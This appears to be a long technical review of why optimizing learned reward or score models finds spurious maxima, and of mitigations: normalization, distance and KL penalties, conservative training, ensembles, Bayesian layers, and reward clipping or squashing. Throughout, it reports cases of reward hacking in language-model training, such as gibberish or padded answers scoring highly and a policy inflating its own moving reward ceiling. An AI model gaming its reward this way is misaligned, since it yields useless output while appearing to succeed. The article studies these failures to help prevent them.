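The paper gives a different bound, n·√(C·max|y|/λ), where n is the number of examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. This can't be right in general, because doubling all the labels doubles the prediction but raises the printed bound by only 41%. For example, a network with normalization directly after its first layer has K(x, x) equal to C everywhere. If it is trained on a single example with the label 4, then λ = C and the printed bound is 2, but the network outputs 4 at that example. The bound derived above gives 4. One slip in the proof is bounding the length of y by √(n·max|y|) instead of √n·max|y|. This doesn't affect the conclusion that the prediction is bounded.

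The same kernel shows where the maximum can be. With one input and normalization directly after the first layer, the kernel depends only on the difference between the angles arctan(x/σ_b) and arctan(x′/σ_b), where σ_b is the scale of the random starting biases. This maps the number line onto a half circle from −90° to 90°. In the paper's experiments σ_b is 0.1, so x = 1 is at 84.3° and x = 10 is at 89.4°, which leaves less than 6° for everything beyond x = 1. If the prediction is still rising at 90°, it approaches its limit from below, and the supremum may again be at infinity. If it peaks at a smaller angle, the maximum is at a finite input.

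### Experiments with finite networks

The team trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Without normalization, the networks continued the trend at the edge of the data. With normalization before either hidden layer or both, the outputs soon levelled off, and the position made little difference. Levelling off was wrong for the straight line, and the paper notes that bounded extrapolation isn't always correct.

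In a second test, the networks used nine physical and chemical properties of proteins to predict a measure of structural difference. The team trained the networks only on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms, but also tested them on larger ones. R² is the share of the variation in the outcomes that the predictions explain.

| Model | R², smaller proteins | R², larger proteins |
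|---|---|---|
| Network with normalization before both hidden layers | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Network without normalization | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The network without normalization made more extreme predictions for the larger proteins. But a decision tree's predictions also stop growing outside its training data, and decision trees did worst, so bounded output alone can't explain the normalized network's better accuracy. Normalization also helped when networks estimated ages from photographs of people whose ethnic group was missing from the training data. Neither test used an optimizer to search for the highest prediction.

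### One network or all networks that fit

Proposition 3.4 of the same paper states that for some networks with layer normalization, the supremum of |f(x)| over all inputs and all weights that minimize the training loss is infinite. This only seems to contradict the paper's main theorem, because the supremum is taken over weights as well as inputs.

The proof adds large constants to the activations before normalization. Take the four activations x, −x, c and −c. Their mean is 0 and their variance is (x² + c²)/2. If the next layer multiplies the normalized first activation by c/√2, the result is

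x·c/√(x² + c²).

With c = 1,000, the network's output at x = 10 is 9.9995, so near the data it behaves almost as if it had no normalization. Its output still can't exceed 1,000. A larger c fits the data more closely and raises this limit, so no single limit holds for all the networks that fit.

The output of any fixed network of this kind is bounded if its whole signal passes through the normalization, because the normalized list of d activations has length at most √d and the remaining layers compute a continuous function of it. The bound can be very large unless training keeps it small. The theorem for very wide networks shows that gradient descent from ordinary random starting weights keeps it small in that setting.

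### Ceilings for Q-functions

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, use this kind of ceiling to stabilize a critic. If the last hidden layer of the critic applies normalization and then ReLUs, and w is the list of output weights, then

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

for every action, including actions missing from the data. This form assumes that the normalized activations have length at most 1. With the usual formula their length can be √d, so the ceiling is √d·‖w‖, or 16 times as high for 256 units. Many implementations also multiply each normalized activation by a learned factor, which can raise the ceiling further but not remove it. The ceiling also moves during training, because w changes.

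Ball and colleagues' agent learns half from recorded data and half from its own new trials. In one test, the recorded data was only 22 expert demonstrations of robotic-hand tasks. With normalization, the agent did better than earlier methods that had more data, but without it the agent made no progress on any of the tasks. They also compared ways of regularizing the critic and found that weight decay did worse than an ensemble of critics in all three groups of tasks.

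The method does not try to move the maximum, because the agent should be free to try unfamiliar actions that may be good. If a high value at an untried action is wrong, trying the action provides data that correct it. An agent that learns only from recorded data gets no such correction, so PARS also lowers the critic's values outside the data.

### Steep slopes under a low ceiling

A bounded output can still change sharply between nearby inputs. In the example with activations x and 0 and ε = 0.01, normalization raises the slope at x = 0 from 1 to 5 and lowers it at x = 10 to 0.00004.

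*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) studies batch normalization, which rescales each unit across a group of examples instead of each example across units. It proves that the steepness of the whole network can grow exponentially with depth, even when the weight matrices only rotate or reflect the signal and all activations have a fixed overall size.

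Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that each normalization layer reduces steepness and that many layers reduce it exponentially. The two results rest on different assumptions. Than shows that layer normalization multiplies small changes by at most 1/√(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the activations. This factor is small if the activations vary widely, as Than assumes, but it can be as large as 1/√ε, or 10 for ε = 0.01, if they are nearly equal. Soleymani and colleagues use nearly degenerate inputs, for which normalization can enlarge small differences at layer after layer. In their experiments on three image collections, noise that added new patterns to an image reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise made from the image's own patterns. A search for high outputs could exploit such steepness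 near the data, even if the network's output has a low upper bound.

### Connections that bypass the normalization

The ceiling holds only if every path from the input to the output passes through a normalization. Many deep networks have residual connections, which, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, add a block's input back to its output. If a block receives h and computes F from the normalized version of h, it outputs

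h + F(normalized h).

The second term is bounded but h isn't, so a leftover slope of 0.05 in x2 can pass through any number of such blocks, and the output still rises along a straight line.

A normalization after the last block makes the output bounded again, as in the reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Normalizing directly after the first linear layer also works, because the residual connections then carry only bounded values. The theorem for very wide networks extends to many architectures that begin this way. But if a critic also feeds the raw action into a later layer, the action bypasses that first normalization, and the output is no longer bounded unless another normalization follows.

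## What changes when the search is kept near the training data?

Changing the network limits its maximum output, but that maximum may still lie at the edge of the allowed inputs. Another approach leaves the network unchanged and penalizes inputs during the search for being far from the training examples. Even a small penalty gives the penalized score a finite maximum when the network's output is unbounded, provided that the penalty grows fast enough with distance.

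### Penalties on distance

A ReLU network can't outrun a straight line. Let S be its largest end slope over all directions of length 1, and let C be the constant that limits the difference between f and its bias-free copy f₀. Then f(x) ≤ C + S·‖x‖ for every input x, and subtracting (λ/2)·‖x‖² leaves at most

C + S·‖x‖ − (λ/2)·‖x‖².

For any positive penalty weight λ, the penalized reward falls without limit as x moves away from the origin. All inputs that score at least as well as the origin therefore lie within some finite distance of it, and the maximum is among them. The same argument works for any penalty that grows faster than linearly.

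A penalty on x2 alone is enough to give the penalized g a maximum at a finite point. At x1 = 1 the penalized output is 1 + 0.05·x2 − λ·x2²/2. Its slope in x2 is 0.05 − λ·x2, so it peaks at x2 = 0.05/λ.

| λ | Best x2 without limits | Best x2 in the box from −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 10 |

In the last row the optimizer stops at the edge of the box, as it would without a penalty. Keeping x2 within the range of the training examples requires λ ≥ 0.5. Applying a penalty of that size to x1 as well would leave the maximum at the kink, x1 = 1, because the slope would still be positive just to the left (0.5) and negative just to the right (−1.5). A moderate penalty mostly moves the inputs with weak slopes. The weak slope in g is a mistake, but the penalty would suppress a correct slope of the same size just as much.

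A linear penalty, c·|x2|, does not change the supremum if c is below 0.05 and returns x2 to exactly 0 if c is above it, so choosing c requires knowing the end slope. Gated units need stronger penalties. Without normalization, a gated unit that grows like 0.05·t² overtakes the quadratic penalty unless λ is at least 0.1, and two gated layers that grow like t⁴ overtake it whatever the value of λ.

The penalty also depends on the units of distance. The Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in standard deviations of the data. If the designer's examples are spread evenly, with x1 between 0 and 2 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, the standard deviations are 0.58 and 0.058. The point (1, 10) is then 173 standard deviations from the centre, and a penalty on the squared Mahalanobis distance is 100 times as large for a deviation in x2 as for an equal deviation in x1.

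For text, the distance has to be measured between learned features. Miao and colleagues subtract a penalty based on the Mahalanobis distance between a response's features and those of the ordinary model's responses. The choice of features matters a lot. Yu and colleagues compared their penalty, which uses the reward model's own features, with one that uses a random network's features. When the reward model chose among 512 answers to each school mathematics problem, 71.2% of its choices were correct without a penalty, 74.9% with the best random-feature setting, and 81.0% with the best setting that used its own features.

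### The KL penalty

A policy produces a distribution of outputs, so developers of language models usually penalize its KL divergence from a reference policy π₀, the model before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes

average reward − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over outputs x drawn from π. The best policy under this objective makes each output's probability proportional to π₀(x)·e^(reward/β).

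Suppose π₀ draws x2 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the reward is 0.05·x2. The best policy is then the same distribution with its mean moved to m. The KL divergence is m²/(2·0.1²) = 50·m², so the KL penalty is the quadratic penalty from above with λ = 100·β. With β = 0.01, the mean moves to 0.05.

The KL divergence measures how rare an output is under the reference policy π₀, which may have little to do with how bad the output is. Restricting π₀ to a kind of response it already writes with probability p gives a divergence of log(1/p), so if π₀ pads 10% of its answers, always padding gives a divergence of only 2.3. If π₀ gives each token in a 2,048-token string of gibberish a probability of 1 in 20,000, the string has a log-probability of about −20,000, and writing it just 1% of the time gives a divergence of about 200. A KL penalty therefore prevents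 gibberish far more effectively than it prevents padding.

The penalty can fail when errors are rare but large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, writing the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−cx) for every positive c. When the rewards of π₀'s outputs have such a tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from π₀ is arbitrarily close to zero.

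The construction moves a small share of the probability onto outputs with rewards above a high threshold. The table shows this for a heavy tail, where the probability of a reward above x is x^(−3), and for a light tail, where it is e^(−x).

| Tail | Threshold | Share moved above it | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Heavy | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
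| Light | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| Light | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the departure from π₀ needed for the same gain shrinks almost to zero as the threshold rises. The policy behaves like π₀ in all but 0.001% of cases, so its true quality hardly changes, as long as V has a light tail. With the light tail, the departure needed for that gain never becomes small.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result. If V and X both have light tails, are independent, and V has no upper limit, the true quality of the best policy grows without limit as β shrinks toward zero. Independence matters here. In one of their counterexamples, V is a standard normal variable, and X is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But almost all outputs with very high rewards come from the noisy middle group,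 so selecting for reward can't raise quality above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because within the middle group a higher V still makes a high total more likely.)

Reward models with a built-in ceiling can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, but the same failure occurs in practice if the tail is heavy up to a high enough ceiling. Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses by an ordinary chat model were roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. Uniformly random tokens gave ambiguous results for the larger model. A search for high-scoring token strings on that model reached 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. Using the best string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for so large a divergence.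 A stronger search might find better strings, as the gibberish attacks on a newer reward model suggest, but they would still be so rare in ordinary responses that using them would require a large KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues saw quality fall as the KL divergence grew, which light tails don't explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are dependent in real reward models, so that responses with large positive errors tend to be worse.

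### Training the score to be low off the data

The same problem occurs when engineers look for a better protein, alloy or robot body using only recorded tests, which they do when building and testing each candidate is slow or dangerous. *Design-Bench* (2022) is a standard collection of such problems. The basic method fits a network to the recorded designs and scores, then changes a design by gradient ascent to raise the network's output.

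In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) change how the model is trained instead of penalizing the search.

1. Start from recorded designs and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network.
2. Train the network to fit the recorded scores, and also to lower its output where the ascent ended and raise it at the recorded designs.
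3. After training, start from the best recorded design and take 50 ascent steps again.

The added term in the loss is α times the average output at the ends of the ascents minus the average at the recorded designs. In g, where s is the leftover slope in x2, 50 steps of 0.05 times the slope raise x2 by 2.5·s, so for α = 1 the term pushes s toward zero with a force of 2.5·s. This is 750 times the force from the ordinary squared error, which is only 0.0033·s because x2 barely varies in the examples. The term also flattens correct slopes, so Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically to let the ascent raise the average output by a fixed amount, 0.5 for continuous designs after rescaling the scores.

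With a large enough α and some assumptions about the steepness of the functions, the network provably doesn't overestimate, on average, the value of the designs that the ascent reaches. The guarantee covers the region within 50 steps of the data, which is why the final search also takes 50 steps. It doesn't cover the network's slopes far from the data, so the maximum may still be at infinity.

On seven tasks, the conservative models had an average normalized score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent and 0.852 for ascent on the average of several networks. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 methods on five *Design-Bench* tasks, including four of those seven. Each method proposes 128 designs and is scored by its best one, on a scale where 0 is the worst design in the full dataset and 1 is the best.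 The methods are given only part of that dataset. UGTL, in the last column, is the team's own method.

| Task | Best recorded design | Plain ascent | Conservative model | UGTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot body, 60 numbers | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| D'Kitty robot body, 56 numbers | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Superconductor, 86 numbers | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.460 | 0.535 |
| DNA sequence, length 8 | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
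| DNA sequence, length 10 | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.674 |

On both robots, plain ascent ended with designs worse than the best one it started with, and conservative training fixed this. On the other three tasks it did not help, and on superconductors it lowered the score by 0.05. The short DNA sequences leave little room for extrapolation because the dataset contains 32,898 of the 65,536 possible sequences. Over all five tasks, the conservative model had an average rank of 10.3 out of 25, slightly better than plain ascent at 12.0.

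UGTL had the best average rank, 3.1. It links recorded designs into paths that tend toward higher scores, with each step going to a near neighbour, and trains a generative model on these paths. The model proposes a design by continuing the first half of a recorded path.

Qian and colleagues argue that a network doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, only along the optimizer's path. Accuracy on average is not enough. They cite a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1 that a learner can predict well on average from a moderate number of samples, but for which no method can reliably get closer than about 0.5 to the minimum. If the error in the slope is at most ζ at every point on the path, however, projected gradient descent on a smooth convex function gets within

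(G + ζ)·D/√T + ζ·D

of the minimum. G is the steepest true slope, D is the width of the allowed set and T is the number of steps. More steps shrink the first term but not the second. As a rough guide for g, which isn't smooth, ζ is 0.05 and the box is about 20 wide, so the second term is 1. Limiting x2 to the range of the examples would reduce it to 0.1.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, 2026) train networks to rank good designs above poor ones instead of predicting their scores. Their method scored 0.941 on the Ant task and 0.988 on the shorter DNA sequences. They also prove an upper bound on the ranking error that grows with the distance between the best designs and the training data, and conclude that offline search is unreliable when that distance is large. A growing upper bound doesn't show that the error itself must grow, but the error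 did rise with distance when they trained on the worst 60% of designs for a function with three peaks.

The number of ascent steps is a hidden choice in many of these methods. It matters because errors build up as the search moves away from the data, as *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) points out. Nobody knows when to stop, since the true score can't be seen during the search. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built *SOO-Bench* to test how stable such methods are. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that its tasks include a 22-variable flight path to Saturn.

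Critics in reinforcement learning can use the same kind of training term. Shimizu and colleagues apply it only to actions far from the data. They count an action as far away if an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce recorded actions, reproduces it with an error above the average for recorded actions. They prove that the critic then overestimates by at most ε, assuming that its error near the data is already at most ε.

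### Staying inside the convex hull

A stricter rule limits the search to weighted averages of recorded inputs, which form the convex hull of the data. The hull of finitely many examples is bounded, so a maximum always exists. An exact solver can enforce the rule by adding a weight variable for each example and requiring the weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1.

For g, if the examples fill the rectangle with x1 between 0 and 2 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, the best point in their convex hull is (1, 0.1), where the output is 1.005. The optimizer still goes to the edge of the hull, but the point it reaches is only 0.1 away from (1, 0). The hull is also tighter than a box when inputs vary together. If the examples fill the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the smallest box around them includes (0, 1) but the hull doesn't.

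With many input dimensions, the hull becomes very restrictive. If 2n examples are drawn from a distribution that is symmetric around a centre in n dimensions, their hull has a one-half chance of containing even the centre. For normally distributed examples, the number needed to enclose a typical new draw grows exponentially with n. The hull of 10,004 robot bodies described by 60 numbers may therefore exclude most other bodies from the same source. It can also include bad inputs, because the average of two working designs may not work.

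### Taking the lowest of several scores

An ensemble trains k networks from different random starting weights and uses the lowest of their k outputs, so the score is high only if all k outputs are high. This usually works if a single input such as x2 is idle and each network has a random leftover slope in it. With two networks whose slopes are 0.05 and −0.05, the lower output peaks at x2 = 0. With five networks, the lowest output rises forever only if all five slopes have the same sign, which has a 1 in 16 chance.

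More idle inputs change this. Suppose one network has slopes of 0.05 and 0.01 in two idle inputs, and another has −0.04 and 0.01. They disagree about the first input, but both rise along the second. In general, let w₁, …, w_k be the lists of slopes in the idle inputs. If these lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the equations

w₁·d = 1, …, w_k·d = 1

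always have a solution d. All k networks rise along d at the same rate, so their minimum also rises without limit. Subtracting a multiple of the networks' spread from their average fails in the same direction, because slopes that are all equal have no spread.

The k networks have no common rising direction only if some weighted average of their k lists of slopes is zero, which means that the convex hull of the lists contains the origin. The calculation for the hull of the data therefore applies here too. With m idle inputs and randomly signed slopes, it takes 2m networks to have an even chance that no common rising direction exists. For the 631 nearly empty directions of MNIST, that is 1,262 networks.

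A small ensemble still slows the growth. If the k networks' slope vectors have the same length and are perpendicular, which is nearly true of random vectors with many entries, the steepest common slope is a single network's slope divided by √k. With 631 idle inputs and slopes of ±0.05, five networks reduce it from 1.26 to 0.56. The slope remains positive, so an optimizer with enough steps still reaches the edge.

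The results for robot design vary between studies. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, using the lowest prediction from several networks raised the Ant score only from 0.273 to 0.282, far below the score of the best recorded design. In Trabucco and colleagues' earlier tests, the same method raised the score from 0.293 to 0.479, also below that of the best recorded design.

Ensembles of reward models for text have done better. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) used a gold reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. Taking the ensemble's lowest score nearly eliminated the fall in quality in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, it reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. This result fits the calculation above, since the ensemble removes the errors on which its members disagree and the KL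 penalty limits how far the policy can follow the remaining errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their reward models started from separately pretrained language models than when they shared one pretrained model and differed only in later training. Some errors remained because every member made them. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested shared an error of this kind. They scored wrong answers higher when the answers were stated without hedging, so an ensemble of them would too.

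### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian treatment replaces the network's single set of weights with a distribution over the weights that fit the data. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig show that doing this for the last layer alone keeps a two-class ReLU classifier's confidence away from 1 far from the data. If the score has mean m and variance v, the probability of "yes" is approximately

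σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)).

Along a ray, m grows in proportion to the distance t, and v in proportion to t², so the fraction approaches a constant. In the classifier built from g, the score at (0, t) is 0.05·t. Suppose the uncertainty about the leftover slope, measured as a standard deviation, is also 0.05.

| t | Ordinary classifier | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 62% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 82% |
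| Limit | 100% | 83% |

Confidence still rises as the search moves outward, so the correction lowers the score but its supremum stays infinite. The optimizer should instead use a score that falls with uncertainty, such as the mean minus c standard deviations. In the direction (0, 1), the slope of that score is 0.05 − 0.05c, which is negative for any c above 1.

With 631 idle inputs of this kind and independent uncertainties, c has to exceed √631, or about 25, before the score falls in every direction. That setting is very cautious and would also reject many good inputs. But it gives a finite maximum, because the Bayesian variance is positive in every direction. A small ensemble can't do this for any c, because its members agree exactly in some directions.

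## Does clipping or squashing the reward move its maximum?

Developers can also transform the score before the optimizer receives it. Squashing passes the score through a function such as the sigmoid, and clipping lowers every score above a ceiling to that ceiling. Squashing leaves the maximum at the same input, unless the optimizer sums or averages scores or weighs them against a penalty. Clipping can leave many inputs tied for the highest score, and the search method then determines which one the optimizer returns.

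### Squashing keeps the order of inputs

If h is strictly increasing, then h(f(x)) is greater than h(f(y)) exactly when f(x) is greater than f(y), so the input with the highest f also has the highest h(f). The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so applying it to g changes the values but not their order.

| Input | g | σ(g) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.731 |
| (1, 10) | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| (1, 100) | 6 | 0.998 |

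Unlike a saturating unit inside the network, a sigmoid applied to the output can't change how inputs rank by reward. So on the box where x2 runs from −10 to 10, σ(g) still peaks at (1, 10). Without the box, the sigmoid lowers the supremum from infinity to 1, but no input reaches 1.

Gradient ascent on σ(g) also follows the same path as on g, but more slowly. The slope of σ(g) is the slope of g times σ(g)·(1 − σ(g)), a factor that is the same for x1 and x2. This factor is 0.20 where g is 1, 0.0025 where g is 6 and 0.000045 where g is 10. An optimizer with a limited number of steps may therefore stop earlier on that path, which can look as if the maximum had moved.

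Rounding eventually creates ties even when the squashing function is strictly increasing. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of any number above about 17.3 comes out as exactly 1. A plain sigmoid applied to the reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked would therefore give both an average GPT-5 answer and the best gibberish a score of 1.

Squashing also has no effect on best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. The same is true of the training objectives in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) and *BOND* (2024), which train a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling and use only a response's rank among the reference model's responses. In *BOND*, the reward is the logarithm of the share of those responses that a response beats. A response that beats 99% of them gets about −0.01, and the best possible response gets 0, however high its raw score.

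The *BOND* team conjectures that this makes the method more robust to reward hacking. It does remove the extra influence of extremely high scores. But Gao and colleagues found that response quality also falls under best-of-n sampling when n is large, and squashing the scores would not have changed which responses were selected.

### Sums, gambles and penalties

Squashing can change the best choice when the optimizer maximizes a sum of rewards. Suppose one plan earns rewards of 3 and then 0, and another earns 1 and then 1. The first plan has the higher total, 3 to 2. If a sigmoid is applied to each reward, the first plan earns 0.953 + 0.500 = 1.453 and the second earns 0.731 + 0.731 = 1.462, so the second plan has the higher total. The sigmoid compresses the difference between 1 and 3 more than the difference between 0 and 1.

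Squashing can also change how gambles rank, for the same reason. An even chance of a reward of 3 or 0 averages 1.5, which is better than a certain 1. After squashing, the gamble averages 0.726 and the certain reward becomes 0.731. Language model training averages rewards over many prompts, because the same weights serve all of them. If an update would greatly improve the answer to one prompt and make another answer slightly worse, squashing can change whether the update raises the average reward.

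A penalty has a similar effect. With a quadratic penalty of weight 0.05 on x2, the best x2 for g was 1. If the designer squashes g before subtracting the penalty, the optimizer maximizes

σ(1 + 0.05·x2) − 0.025·x2²

along x1 = 1. The slope of the first term is now about 0.05 × 0.196 instead of 0.05, and the best x2 drops to about 0.2. Making the penalty five times stronger would have done the same. Squashing strengthens a penalty most where the score is highest, because the sigmoid is flattest there.

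Squashing the reward also changes the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights each output's original probability by e^(reward/β). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical study of why training can strengthen habits such as agreeing with the user, points out that a few rare responses with extremely high rewards can dominate this weighting. Suppose ordinary responses score 0 and one response in a billion scores 30. With β = 1, the factor e^30 is about 10 trillion, so the best policy gives the rare response more than 99.9% of the time. If a sigmoid is applied to the reward, the scores become 0.5 and about 1. The rare response is then weighted only about 1.65 times as much as an ordinary one, so its probability stays near one in a billion.

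Bounding the reward also prevents the problem that Kwa and colleagues found with heavy-tailed rewards, where the average reward can rise by a large amount with almost no KL divergence. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that raising the average by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least 2Δ². A gain of 0.1 requires at least 0.02, however rare the high-reward outputs are.

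This protection depends on β. With β = 0.005, the factor for the rare response becomes e^100, and the best policy again writes almost only that response. A developer who squashes the reward and then weakens the penalty to speed up learning may lose this protection.

### Clipping creates ties

Clipping g at 1 gives min(g, 1), which equals 1 wherever g is at least 1. On the box, this region is a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0.5, 10) and (1.5, 10). Its area is 5 and the area of the box is 40, so the clipped reward is at its maximum on an eighth of the box. The designer's optimum is the corner (1, 0), and the maximum before clipping, (1, 10), is on the opposite side.

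The clipped function is still a ReLU network, because min(g, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − g). Its end slope in the direction (0, 1) is zero, so it reaches its maximum even without a box. But inputs arbitrarily far out also reach that maximum.

An exhaustive search may return any point of the triangle. If it picks one at random, x2 is 6.7 on average, and the chance that x2 is below 0.1, as it is in the training examples, is one in 10,000.

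Gradient ascent does much better if it starts near the data. From (0.5, 0), it moves mainly along x1 and reaches the plateau near (1, 0.025), where the slope is zero and the search stops. Without clipping, it would continue to x2 = 10. If the search starts at (0.5, 8) with clipping, it stops near (0.6, 8), which is bad in both coordinates.

It also depends on the ceiling.

| Ceiling | Share of the box that ties | Ascent from (0.5, 0) stops near |
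|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | (0.9, 0.02) |
| 1 | 12.5% | (1, 0.025) |
| 1.005 | 12% | (1, 0.1) |
| 1.4 | 0.5% | (1, 8) |
| 1.5 or more | a single point | (1, 10) |

A ceiling that is too low stops the search before x1 reaches its best value, and one that is too high hardly helps. The designer doesn't know the true maximum but can use the highest output on the training examples, which for g is 1.005. This choice assumes that nothing better exists outside the data. If the slope in x2 were correct, the optimizer would miss a real improvement because it gets no signal above the ceiling.

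Designers sometimes want a plateau. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes a reward for keeping answers short that equals 1 for any length up to a lower threshold and 0 for any length beyond an upper one. Between them, it equals 1 − x², where x is the fraction of the distance from the lower threshold to the upper one. With thresholds of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, for example, an answer of 2,000 tokens gets 1 − (1/3)² = 0.89. An answer of 900 tokens already gets 1, so the reward gives no incentive to shorten it. But answers of 5,000 and 50,000 tokens both get 0, so there is also no direct incentive to cut an answer from 50,000 tokens to 5,000.

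### Reward clipping in Atari games

Clipping became common in deep reinforcement learning through Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained the same kind of network on seven games whose scores had very different scales. During training, it replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. This limited the size of the training errors, so one learning rate worked for all the games, but the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

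The clipping applies to each reward before the agent adds them up, so it can change which plan is best. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost earns at least 100 points and eating a pellet earns a quarter of that or less, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). After clipping, each is worth 1, so two pellets are worth more than a ghost. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that if all the nonzero rewards in a game exceed 1, the agent learns to collect rewards as often as possible instead of maximizing their sum.

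*Observe and Look Further* (2018) illustrates a plateau with a bowling game that has a single throw. If the reward is the number of pins hit, clipping it at 1 makes every policy that hits at least one pin optimal. The paper instead applies a squashing function h to the Q-values. To compute a training target, its method undoes the squashing of the next state's value, adds the reward and squashes the total. A plan with rewards 3 and 0 then gets h(3) and a plan with rewards 1 and 1 gets h(2), so the order is correct for any strictly increasing h. In games with random outcomes, the method averages squashed values, so the order of gambles can still change.

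The evidence on whether Atari agents need clipping is mixed. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* replaces clipping with a method that continually rescales the training targets. It reports that agents did worse on some games with unclipped rewards, because removing clipping changes the problem, and frequent small rewards can be easier to learn from than rare large ones. *DNA* (2022), which uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, found no advantage in clipping rewards over rescaling them.

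The convention has nevertheless persisted. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes clipping as making the reward only partly visible, since the agent cannot tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* accepts clipping for many Atari experiments but warns that it can hide important trade-offs in areas such as healthcare and drone control.

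### Bounded rewards for language models

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of limiting a reward model's score. In their main experiment, they trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO. The reward model was trained on about 33,000 comparisons and scored the preferred answer higher in about 70% of test cases. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained policy's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

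When the raw score was the reward, it kept rising, but the win rate fell once the score passed about 6. Some of the answers were strings of impressive words. One policy, asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, wrote about "sculpting celestial gardens".

The team first tried two simple limits. One was a fixed ceiling, min(r, 5), and the other was a larger KL coefficient, 0.1 instead of 0.01. Both lowered the reward-model score and raised the win rate. Their own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), instead uses

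σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of an answer to the same prompt by the model before reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the predicted probability that a person prefers the new answer. PAR reached about the same reward-model score as the run with the larger KL coefficient, but a higher win rate.

The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of test prompts, after one pass through the training data.

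| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.4% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Minus the running mean, divided by the running standard deviation | 0.1% |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest scores so far | 70.9% |
| PAR | 75.4% |

The clipped version in the second row failed because its ceiling moved. If recent scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling is 3, but once they average 10 with the same standard deviation, it is 11. The policy could therefore raise the ceiling by raising its own scores, and its answers ended up more than three times as long as the original model's.

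Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores is linear, so it doesn't by itself change which answer scores highest. It probably helped by making reward differences smaller relative to the KL penalty. In a second pass of training, its win rate fell, while PAR's stayed high.

Subtracting r_ref matters because the sigmoid is steep only near zero. If the starting model's answers score about 4, the plain sigmoid's slope there is 0.018, compared with 0.25 for the centred version, so early improvements raise the reward about a fourteenth as much. In the experiments, centred sigmoid and tanh rewards gave higher win rates than uncentred ones, and a single reference answer per prompt was enough. With a version that was steepest 3 points above the reference answer's score, the model learned slowly at first and reward hacking appeared later.

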